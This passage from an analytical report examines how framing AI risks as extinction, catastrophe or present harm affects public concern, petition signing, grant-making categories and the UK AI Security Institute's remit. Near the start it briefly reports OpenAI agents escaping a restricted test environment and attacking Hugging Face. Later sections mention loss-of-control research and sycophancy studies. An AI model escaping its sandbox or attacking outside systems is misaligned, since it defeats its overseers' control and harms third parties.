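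The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details became public of a real incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident, and participants began to treat catastrophic risks as plausible. Most had not heard of the attack.

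The comparison is rough because Engagious had no control group and also changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them. Still, the two rounds are a reason for caution about crediting the extinction label with a rise in concern in 2026. In these groups, a description of a real incident succeeded where a warning from famous people had failed, and the wider public was hearing about the incident and the warnings at the same time.

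### Which messages people say would make them act

Campaigners often care less about people's average level of concern than about whether they will act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

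The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent answered 15 questions and so saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scores around zero. The advantage over ordinary rating scales is that respondents cannot rate every message as very important.

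Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Because the method makes readers choose between messages, it measures only relative appeal. It would rank the themes from first to last whether all 18 messages could persuade a third of readers to sign a petition or none could persuade anybody. Each theme also had only three messages. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real pulled down the mental health average, while the other two scored about zero.

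Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for existential risk to people avoiding reminders of death, struggling to grasp exponential growth, and seeing no connection to their own lives. The test did not vary any of these factors. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death but had middling scores, which suggests that mass death alone does not make a message score poorly. People may find a weapon easier to picture than a loss of control over machines.

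The authors, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, have a stake in the answer because they want to mobilise the public behind stronger rules for AI. They also believe that extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a June 2025 survey, and the paper's strategy depends on such themes doing well. The focus group results complicate that strategy, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

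Extinction ranked last in a British trial, as it had in the American test, but jobs ranked second to environmental harms. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, jobs 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The American test had no environmental theme to compare with jobs, so the top-ranked harm depends partly on which harms are tested.

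Social Change Lab also works for people who want to mobilise the public. Its director proposed experiments of this kind in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding request, to give campaigners evidence they could use immediately. By the end of the British trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The essay does not break this figure down by what people had read, so it cannot show that those who read about extinction signed less often.

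The essay finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. The campaign group PauseAI drew around 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures. But the two cases differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Signing a petition is easier than travelling to a march, and the Pennsylvania petitioners were trying to stop a particular building near their homes.

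### Signatures and donations

Researchers often assume that messages that change attitudes more also change behaviour more. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this by having 14,779 British adults talk to an AI model for a few minutes. The control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. In the other groups, the researchers had instructed the model to persuade the participant to sign a real petition. Anyone who agreed then had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

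The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second. They also led participants in the first study to give the organisation behind the petition about £0.08 more, out of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4.

But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose together perfectly. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on so few data points, and the first is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. Still, in the second study, telling a model to fill the conversation with facts about the issue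 was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

None of the petitions concerned extinction from AI. The closest were one on the risk of nuclear war and one against facial recognition, and a personal conversation differs from a headline. The finding still weakens any inference from the rankings by Trippenbach and colleagues to what people would do, because those rankings compare messages by what people say about them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports a similar result for climate campaigns. People said gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent ones did better in a test on 350,000 people.

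Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. If this holds for AI, an extinction warning could persuade few members of the general public and still prompt the few people who already fear extinction to donate, volunteer or apply for jobs. That would matter to organisations that depend on a small number of committed supporters, but a survey of average opinion would miss it. Hoes and Gilardi included two petition measures among the 19 outcomes across their studies, but their article focuses on concern and does not report the petition results.

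### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on decision-makers. In late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Every email discussed AI policy and invited the recipient to a webinar for state legislators that December.

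They wrote six versions, combining three kinds of content with two frames. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and the control offices received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of content had one version that emphasised economic and technological competition and another that emphasised ethical and social effects. Schiff and Schiff explain in a later article that a story about competition might describe the rivalry between the United States and China, while a story about ethics might describe Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

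The researchers counted clicks on the links, registrations for the webinar and attendance at it. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If 50 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean 67 of every 1,000, and the other 933 would not have engaged.

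The choice between the competition and ethics frames made no detectable difference in either party. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing risk labels, and it suggests that legislators' offices were as willing to read about wrongful arrests as about China. The result doesn't show that labels never matter to legislators, because both frames described concrete matters already in the news, and the experiment didn't include an extinction frame or any other warning of catastrophe.

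The study also measured only a modest form of attention. A click may have come from a briefly curious assistant, and the researchers did not track whether anyone who clicked later sponsored a bill or voted to fund an agency. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, which resembles the pattern at Harvard, where newcomers shifted most. Legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more.

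Some evidence suggests that the extinction label can persuade politicians even where it fails with the public. According to the essay on the British trial, ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used the label to persuade more than a hundred members of the UK Parliament from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. No one knows how many would have agreed if the same team had made the same requests in terms of national security or child protection. It is also much easier for a backbencher to endorse a measure in public than for a minister to commit a budget to it.

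### Why individual concern does not settle a budget

People can become more concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about others, but when a budget is fixed, spending more on one danger leaves less for the rest. Suppose a foundation's five committee members have $10 million for a single programme, either audits of biased software or research on controlling future AI systems. On a scale from 1 to 10, each member rates their concern about bias at 8 and their concern about loss of control at 7. After they attend a persuasive talk about extinction, each still rates bias at 8 but now rates loss of control at 9.

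Concern about bias has not fallen, so a survey like the one by Hoes and Gilardi would find no distraction. But if the members fund whatever worries them most, the audits lose the whole $10 million. This would probably not have happened with the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi measured, because respondents still rated immediate harms as more likely, but a foundation's staff may start from quite different ratings. The budget rule also matters. If the committee could persuade its board to add another $10 million, it could fund both programmes, and the wider dispute over distraction depends partly on how often new money appears in this way.

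A large change in managers' concern can also leave a budget unchanged, for example when a government department has committed most of next year's money to salaries and contracts before anyone hears a warning.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals, but does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

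Committees also differ from survey samples in that their members influence one another. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, choosing at random which information they received. Lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, according to a Niskanen Center interview about such research. One briefing may therefore change several votes, or none if it reaches a member whom nobody follows. A survey average cannot show which would happen, because each respondent answers alone.

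### What an experiment on grant-makers would need

The participants would have to be people who allocate money, and to allocate some during the experiment. A donor could set aside $1 million, ask a few hundred grant officers how they would divide it among the same ten proposals, and then fund the proposals according to one officer's answer, chosen by lottery. Each officer would have a reason to choose carefully, because their answer might be the one used.

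It is difficult to test identical proposals under different headings because each heading has to be true. A project that tests whether AI models can break into hospital networks could accurately be headed "catastrophic risk", "security" or "present harm", and comparing the awards officers make under each heading would show how much the heading affects funding. A project on biased loan decisions could not be labelled an extinction risk without a misleading change to its description. The control version should have a plain heading, such as the project's technical name, so that officers in every group read the same amount of text.

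Two variations would make the results much more informative. The first would give some officers a fixed sum and let others request extra money from a reserve. If the extinction label raised one project's award and lowered the others in the fixed-sum group, but left the others unchanged where a reserve was available, the budget rule would be as much a cause of the crowding out as the label. The second would vary whether proposals explained what the grant was likely to achieve. This would test whether the management research's prediction about credible remedies holds for people who control money.

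Finding enough participants is the main obstacle. Suppose that officers give an average of 30% of the money to work on extreme risks, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points between two labels. The usual formula gives the number of officers for each label:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 251.

The first bracket reflects the 5% significance threshold and the 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the second compares the spread of answers with the size of the effect. Comparing two labels would take about 500 officers, which may be more than the number of people who make grants for AI research. If the true difference were 10 points, 63 officers for each label would be enough. If colleagues discuss the proposals before deciding, these numbers are counts of committees, not officers, because members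 of the same committee no longer give independent answers.

A study would need fewer officers if each one judged many proposals, with the labels varying from one proposal to the next. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills, which gave him far more decisions to study than he had legislators. But an experienced officer who reads 16 proposals in an afternoon may notice that the labels seem arbitrary and start to ignore them, or may guess the study's purpose and correct for it.

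An experiment inside a working foundation would avoid some of this artificiality. If applicants consented, staff could randomly assign the heading under which reviewers saw each eligible application, then record the scores, the final awards and the next year's programme budget. The budget would take longest to measure, and if reviewers had discussed the applications with each other by then, the difference between the groups would be less clear.

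## How grant-makers use risk categories to direct money

A foundation usually rules out most kinds of application long before a reviewer scores any. Its trustees choose a cause area, and its managers hire people who know it. The new staff write a call for proposals, and applicants describe their work in the terms of the call.

### From a cause area to a call for proposals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in AI safety, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for funders and grant-seekers in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI safety is one of about a dozen cause areas it funds, but 43 of its 119 staff who work on grants are on AI-focused teams.

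Those positions largely determine how much money can move. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that a new grant-maker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, most of the money would usually sit in an account. Because the post was meant to attract applicants, it may overstate the job's importance. Even if the true figure is a third as high, hiring for one risk category instead of another would direct many times more money than the salary.

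The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also chose funding categories and people to lead them while it was still working out its first grants in each. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* named one head for "AI resilience" and another for life sciences.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work in six subject areas, including law and international agreements. It excluded governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks. Applicants first submitted a short form. Staff judged it mainly on the applicant's track record, strategic judgment and explanation of how the project would make a global catastrophe less likely or less severe. Coefficient told applicants that familiarity with the outlook behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, although it expected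 many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

Coefficient listed a database of AI incidents as an example of eligible work. Such a database could record wrongful arrests and biased loan decisions as well as near-misses with dangerous models, but applicants have good reason to write mostly about the near-misses. This is the issue selling that Dutton and Ashford described, done from outside the organisation. The proposal's wording may then change the work itself, because an applicant who has promised to help prevent catastrophes needs detailed fields for what a model was capable of, and may never enter the loan decisions. Nobody seems to have compared applicants' early drafts with what they finally built, so how often this happens is a guess.

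The label also covers more than it appears to. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, an earlier version of the same call, warned of "catastrophic harm" in its main text but mentioned the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity only in a footnote. A reader who searched the main text for "existential risk" could miss that the call was partly about it.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* argues that any industry whose failures can cause serious harm needs safety institutions, such as certification authorities in aviation and deposit insurance in finance, and that AI has only begun to get its own.

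Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists funding of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. Its policy for the call, stated in *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, is to automatically filter out any "submissions not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI", along with those that its systems flag as AI-generated.

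Two founders with similar teams of engineers and statisticians might apply for grants, one to test whether lending models discriminate and the other to test whether models can break into hospital networks. Under an ordinary scoring system, the lending project could make up for a low severity score with a low cost or a near-certain result. If the grant-maker filters by severity first, it rejects the lending project before considering either.

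Coefficient uses the filter to manage the volume of submissions. It designed this call for catastrophic risks and has limited staff time, so reading proposals it has already decided not to fund would delay the rest. The filter therefore does not show that Coefficient's staff think discrimination in lending is unimportant.

The filter probably rejects only a small share of the founders the category excludes. Coefficient expects many of its most promising founders to come through talent scouts, events and referrals, for which it pays a bounty, and scouts will look for people who fit the call. Other founders will read the condition and not apply. Even a complete log of filtered submissions would miss both the founders scouts pass over and those who never apply.

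Coefficient also funds some work on AI's other effects, under different headings. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) lists a Coefficient call with $10 million to $30 million for projects that improve health and economic outcomes in a world that transformative AI might reshape. The lending project might qualify if its founder could show an effect on people's incomes, but she would have to write a different proposal, for different reviewers and a much smaller budget.

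### How much money, and at what stage

Funders' announcements mix several stages of giving. A *pledge* is a public promise. Money is *allocated* or *committed* once a funder has set it aside or approved it for a purpose, and *paid* once the recipient has it. Some organisations only *recommend* grants, and the donors they advise decide whether to pay. The table gives the main figures as of 1 November 2026. Manifund compiled those for Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, largely from the funders' own statements.

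| Funder | Period | Amount | Stage | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $409 million | Grants in its public database | Total of two funds, one of which also covers risks other than AI |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Committed | Its own figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Forecast of commitments | Accounts differ on whether this is all for AI |
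| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | Over $60 million | Directed, mostly through advice to donors | A later figure of over $75 million covers all its causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2026 | $200 million | Target | Longview has removed the page that gave it |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34 million | Recommended | 88 grants, most of them on existential risk from AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $63 million | Recommended | Main round only; the fund has already revised it down once |
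| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | June 2026 | Over $130 million | Being finalised | No list of grants by 1 November |
| Humanity AI | 2025 to 2030 | $500 million | Pledged | Includes members' own "aligned" grants |
| Humanity AI, pooled fund | May 2026 | $8 million | Awarded | Leaves out aligned grants |
| Humanity AI, open call | September 2026 | $10 million | Reserved | Applications closed on 21 October |

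Manifund got the $409 million by adding $324.3 million from Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks in general. This total can change as grant records are revised. In the two weeks to 1 October, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

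Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million in funding for 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. It lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026, which suggests that the $1 billion is for AI alone. Manifund, however, describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include engineered pandemics, so it is safer not to treat the whole sum as AI money.

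Coefficient's public database is also incomplete for 2026, so the organisation's spending on AI appears to have fallen. The database lists $287 million for the two funds so far this year ($240.6 million and $46.3 million), but Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. One missing grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

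Pledges overstate the money paid out by more than grant databases understate it. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. Its widely reported plan to invest at least $1 billion in a year also covers far more than AI's dangers. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, about as much as the Foundation was finalising in June for AI resilience.

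Adding the rows together would also count some money twice. Longview mostly recommends grants for wealthy donors to make, and those donors may report the same gifts. Coefficient gave a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, so part of that money could appear under both funders. Recipients' announcements create the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to one research group from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Including that money in both the funders' totals and FAR.AI's would count it twice. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture.

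Some funds also share donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but in 2026 Moskovitz provided $29 million of its $63 million round. If he gave that money directly, the table does not count it twice. The field still has fewer independent backers than a list of funds suggests, and if Moskovitz and his wife changed their minds about which risks matter, the funding in several rows of the table would change.

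### How much "aligned" grant-making is new

Humanity AI is the largest recent philanthropic pledge to address AI's effects on jobs, education, culture and democracy. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced it on 14 October on behalf of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund, and each foundation also makes "aligned" grants from its own portfolio.

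The first awards from the pool came seven months later. The total in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) combines $8 million for named recipients with $10 million for an open call that had not yet begun. Ford Foundation's copy of the announcement lists ten grants of $500,000 and $3 million for a project on public participation in decisions about AI. One of the ten grants went to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which had criticised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Humanity AI (2026) opened the call on 10 September.

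The aligned grants are harder to assess. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million of them, including $2 million to help the AI Now Institute expand its work on national security and $1 million for the Pulitzer Center's existing network of journalists who report on AI. Both organisations also received $500,000 from the pool. The aligned and pooled grants are separate, so they can be added together, but adding MacArthur's own contribution to the pool as well would count that money twice.

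Whether the $10 million is *new* depends on what MacArthur would have given without Humanity AI. If a foundation already gave $9 million a year to groups that study AI, it could renew those grants, add $1 million, and truthfully announce $10 million of aligned grants. The new money would be

10 − 9 = $1 million.

MacArthur's announcement gives no such baseline. Several of its grants support work that was already under way. These could be renewals, or the foundation could have decided to give more to groups it trusted. Two director posts suggest some real change, because relabelling existing grants would not require paying for them. Humanity AI has its own executive director, and MacArthur said at the launch that it was hiring a director for a new programme on AI and the economy.

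A better estimate would require data on each foundation's grants to the same kinds of organisation for several years before October 2025, and on its grants in other programmes afterwards. If a foundation spent $5 million more on AI and $5 million less on local journalism, AI groups would receive new money but total philanthropic spending would not rise.

The pool's $8 million and MacArthur's $10 million add up to 3.6% of the $500 million pledge, about a year into a five-year programme. An even pace would have required $100 million by then. The members may still be keeping their promise, because the total leaves out any aligned grants by the other nine foundations, and many programmes start slowly. But until the foundations publish those grants in one list, the $500 million is better evidence of what they want to be known for caring about than of how much organisations can spend.

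AI safety funders also change their labels. Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences now runs its AI safety work as the "Science of Trustworthy AI" and EA Funds replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund under new management. An analyst who counted only grants with "safety" or "long-term" in the programme name would record a fall in both cases, regardless of what the programmes funded.

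Funders can also use the same word differently. Humanity AI's founders listed "security" among their five priorities and gave driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples, whereas officials usually use the word to mean protection from adversaries. The lending project that Project Tailwind would filter out could therefore count as security work at Humanity AI.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) covers only education, work and the economy, and the arts and humanities. It excludes projects that are primarily research and requires that the people most affected by AI lead the work. A team of statisticians who wanted to measure discrimination and publish the results would therefore not qualify, but a tenants' or workers' group that used the same measurements in a campaign might. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, whereas Tailwind's smallest tier has an upper limit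 of $2 million.

### Grants that do not fit the divide

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main purpose is to reduce existential risk from AI, divided its funding round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. Fairness received $8.02 million, about 13% of the total and slightly more than Humanity AI's first pooled grants. That money may not all have gone to work on discrimination, because "fairness" could also cover the distribution of power over future systems. The list of grants in a track is a better guide to what it funds than the track's name.

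The round also shows that a category's planned budget can change. The organisers expected the Freedom track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but it distributed $31.22 million, more than twice as much as the Main track. The fund lets outside recommenders and its donors shape the final amounts, so the planned split changed once they had seen the applications. A foundation that gives each programme a fixed annual sum would have much less room for such a change.

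The OpenAI Foundation groups both kinds of risk under one heading, AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divides it into engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, human control of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. He explains the choice by citing "large, near-term risks and immediate impact", so he does not assume that severe risks are distant. A psychologist who studies how chatbots affect teenagers' friendships and a biologist who works on detecting new pathogens would draw funding from the same programme.

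The boundary of that programme is partly administrative. Zaremba counts AI's economic effects as part of resilience, but the Foundation manages work on them separately because of their scale. An analyst who treated resilience money as the Foundation's whole response to AI's harms would therefore leave out jobs. It would also be wrong to count all of that money as spending on extreme risks, because some of it funds research on teenagers. Outsiders cannot divide the $130 million accurately until the Foundation publishes the grants.

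OpenAI the company, a separate funder, uses a similar classification. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), published under "Safety", offers $5 million for independent research on users aged 13 to 17. Project Tailwind also uses the word "safety", but a proposal for that research would probably fail its first filter.

Some grants from programmes with AI in their names address neither present harms nor extreme risks. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, after a first fund of the same size. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may choose not to use AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that few of the first fund's initial recipients specialised in technology and that they included dance companies. Counting the two funds' $100 million as spending on AI's present harms would greatly overstate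 that spending.

### What grant records can show

Grant records can show a funder's priorities, especially if they include the total for all causes. Manifund notes that Coefficient directed just over $1 billion in 2025, so the $351 million for AI was at most about 35% of the total. If AI spending reaches $1 billion in 2026, Coefficient would have to give almost $3 billion in total for AI's share to stay the same (1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9). Coefficient says it is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare, but its total giving seems unlikely to nearly triple, so AI has probably become a higher priority and is not just growing with the overall budget.

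The records do not show that the word "catastrophic" caused the roughly sixfold rise in two years. Coefficient had already used the word in its earlier governance call, so the category cannot by itself explain the change. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants attributes the urgency to faster progress in AI, AI companies' growing revenue, shorter forecasts of when transformative systems will arrive, and the prospect of new donors whose money the field must be ready to use. This explanation could be a justification after the fact, and other funders could see the same developments but did not all respond in the same way. The category may have mattered because Coefficient already had staff, grantees and criteria for catastrophic risks when the evidence changed, without which it could hardly have approved $352 million in a month.

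Coefficient also says it will keep expanding as long as it finds opportunities worth funding, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. This differs from the threat rigidity that Staw and colleagues described, in which control moves upwards. The reason may be that the programme exists to reduce catastrophic risk, so growing alarm gives it a reason to do more of its normal work.

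Displacement is much harder to see, because grant records list what a funder paid for, not what it would have paid for if the category had not existed. Without a programme on catastrophic risk, Tuna and Moskovitz might have funded audits of biased software, but they might equally have bought malaria nets or kept the money invested. If grant-making is limited by staff time rather than money, as Coefficient maintains, cutting an AI safety grant could leave the money unspent.

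Comparing the two sides' totals does not show how attention to extinction risk affects funding for other AI concerns. Humanity AI began in the same year that Coefficient doubled its AI commitments, so both kinds of funding seem to have grown together. This could happen if they were independent, if alarm about AI helped both, or if Humanity AI's members would have pledged more, perhaps $700 million, had extinction received less attention. The totals also leave out government money, which is allocated under different rules, and most of the ordinary grants that foundations make for civil rights or workers, some of which now deal with AI without mentioning it in their titles.

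Spending in one category sometimes pays for another. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants stay independent of any financial interest. The malaria charity says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, although nobody knows what the shares will be worth. An analyst would need to know about this arrangement to explain why AI investment and malaria funding rose together. Similarly, a researcher studying whether work on extreme risks takes money from work on present harms would need to know how particular donors decide and what they did when one of their options disappeared.

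## How official remits and legal definitions decide which risks get staff

A foundation's trustees can change which risks they fund at their next meeting, but staff at a public agency must work within its *remit*, the official statement of its work, which ministers usually set. Companies face a similar limit when a law requires them to assess some dangers and leaves the rest to their judgment. The wording of a remit or law affects whom an organisation hires. An institute that tests whether models can help someone build a chemical weapon needs chemists with security clearance, while one that tests for discrimination needs social scientists and people who know equality law.

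Britain is a good place to study the effect of such wording, because its government renamed its AI institute and narrowed the institute's stated remit on a known date. In the European Union, the evidence is a series of drafts in which discrimination moved off the list of risks that companies had to assess.

### The UK institute's original remit

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international summit on AI safety. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

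In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the Institute's parent department, presented the paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* to Parliament. Under "Evaluation priorities", the paper listed four areas that early tests would probably cover: capabilities that could help a criminal or a weapon-maker, impacts on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. Impacts on society included privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. DSIT also suggested that the Institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data.

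The Institute had no power to block a model's release, and DSIT stated that the Institute was not a regulator. Its remit therefore determined what its own staff studied but did not bind companies.

Some hiring followed the broad remit. In its February 2024 progress report, the AI Safety Institute said it had hired 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, to lead its work on societal impacts.

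The AI Safety Institute also did some work on bias, and its February 2024 paper on its approach to evaluations included early findings on biased outputs from AI models. Later work on bias is harder to trace. The Institute's blog has about 25 posts from between February 2024 and its renaming as the AI Security Institute, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination. The entry for the February paper does not mention them either, so other posts may also cover work on bias. The Institute's first technical blog post, in May 2024, reported tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence) and of how well safeguards worked. The only early post filed under "Human Influence" described a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like.

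### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He also kept loss of control in the remit, warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

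Kyle told the committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He did not give a budget or staff numbers for either.

Ministers presented the change as a clarification. Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". A DSIT spokesperson went further, telling the technology news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

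Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that the narrower remit risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed, though the government had promised to tackle them. The institute had some stake in this, since DSIT had named it in 2023 as one of the groups whose work the societal evaluations would build on. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

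The critics were right about the remit, because DSIT had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "Evaluation priorities". Its spokesperson was therefore wrong to say "never" about bias, although freedom of speech was not on the list. The February 2024 findings show that the Institute had also acted on that bias priority. It is less clear how much work the new remit ended, because the blog's titles and summaries do not show whether any research on bias was still under way a year later.

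The change also made it harder to hold the Institute to account for its work on bias, regardless of how much it had been doing. Before February 2025, an MP could ask what progress the Institute had made on bias as one of its own priorities, but afterwards the minister could reply that bias was outside the Institute's remit.

### Teams and publications after the change

Kyle made one organisational change along with the new name, launching a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crime and security. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* of May 2025 includes the team's research plans and sets out six areas of risk. The table compares these six areas with those DSIT had listed at the launch.

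| Subject | DSIT's 2023 priorities | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse; dual-use science |
| Loss of control | Its own area | Autonomous systems |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Dual-use capabilities; societal impacts | Human influence |
| Wider effects on society | Societal impacts | Societal resilience |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Criminal misuse, with separate work on abuse material |
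| Bias and discrimination | Societal impacts | Excluded by Kyle |

Most of the topics under the old societal impacts heading had survived under new names. Persuasion research even became more visible, with four of about 70 posts filed under "Human Influence" between the renaming and late October 2026, compared with one of about 25 before. The rise from 4% to just under 6% of posts is too small to mean much. Several posts also have no subject label, and a post about a large experiment counts the same as a short announcement.

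In September 2025 the AI Security Institute published "Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?", which described a large study of people who use AI to find political information. In December it published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. Two posts in 2026 covered sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The Institute also ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work.

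The Institute continued to research misinformation, which its 2023 launch announcement had listed alongside bias, although its new name might suggest otherwise. Its remit excluded "freedom of speech", but it still studied what chatbots tell voters.

The new remit covered some present harms as well as future risks. Fraud and child sexual abuse material are already harming people, and both now had staff because they fitted the word "security". The excluded harms lacked an adversary. The criminal misuse team can study how a criminal clones a woman's voice to trick her father into sending money. But if a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods without anyone intending it, the harm falls outside the remit even if it affects far more people. Loss of control also has no human attacker, but an AI system that resists its operators is itself much like an adversary.

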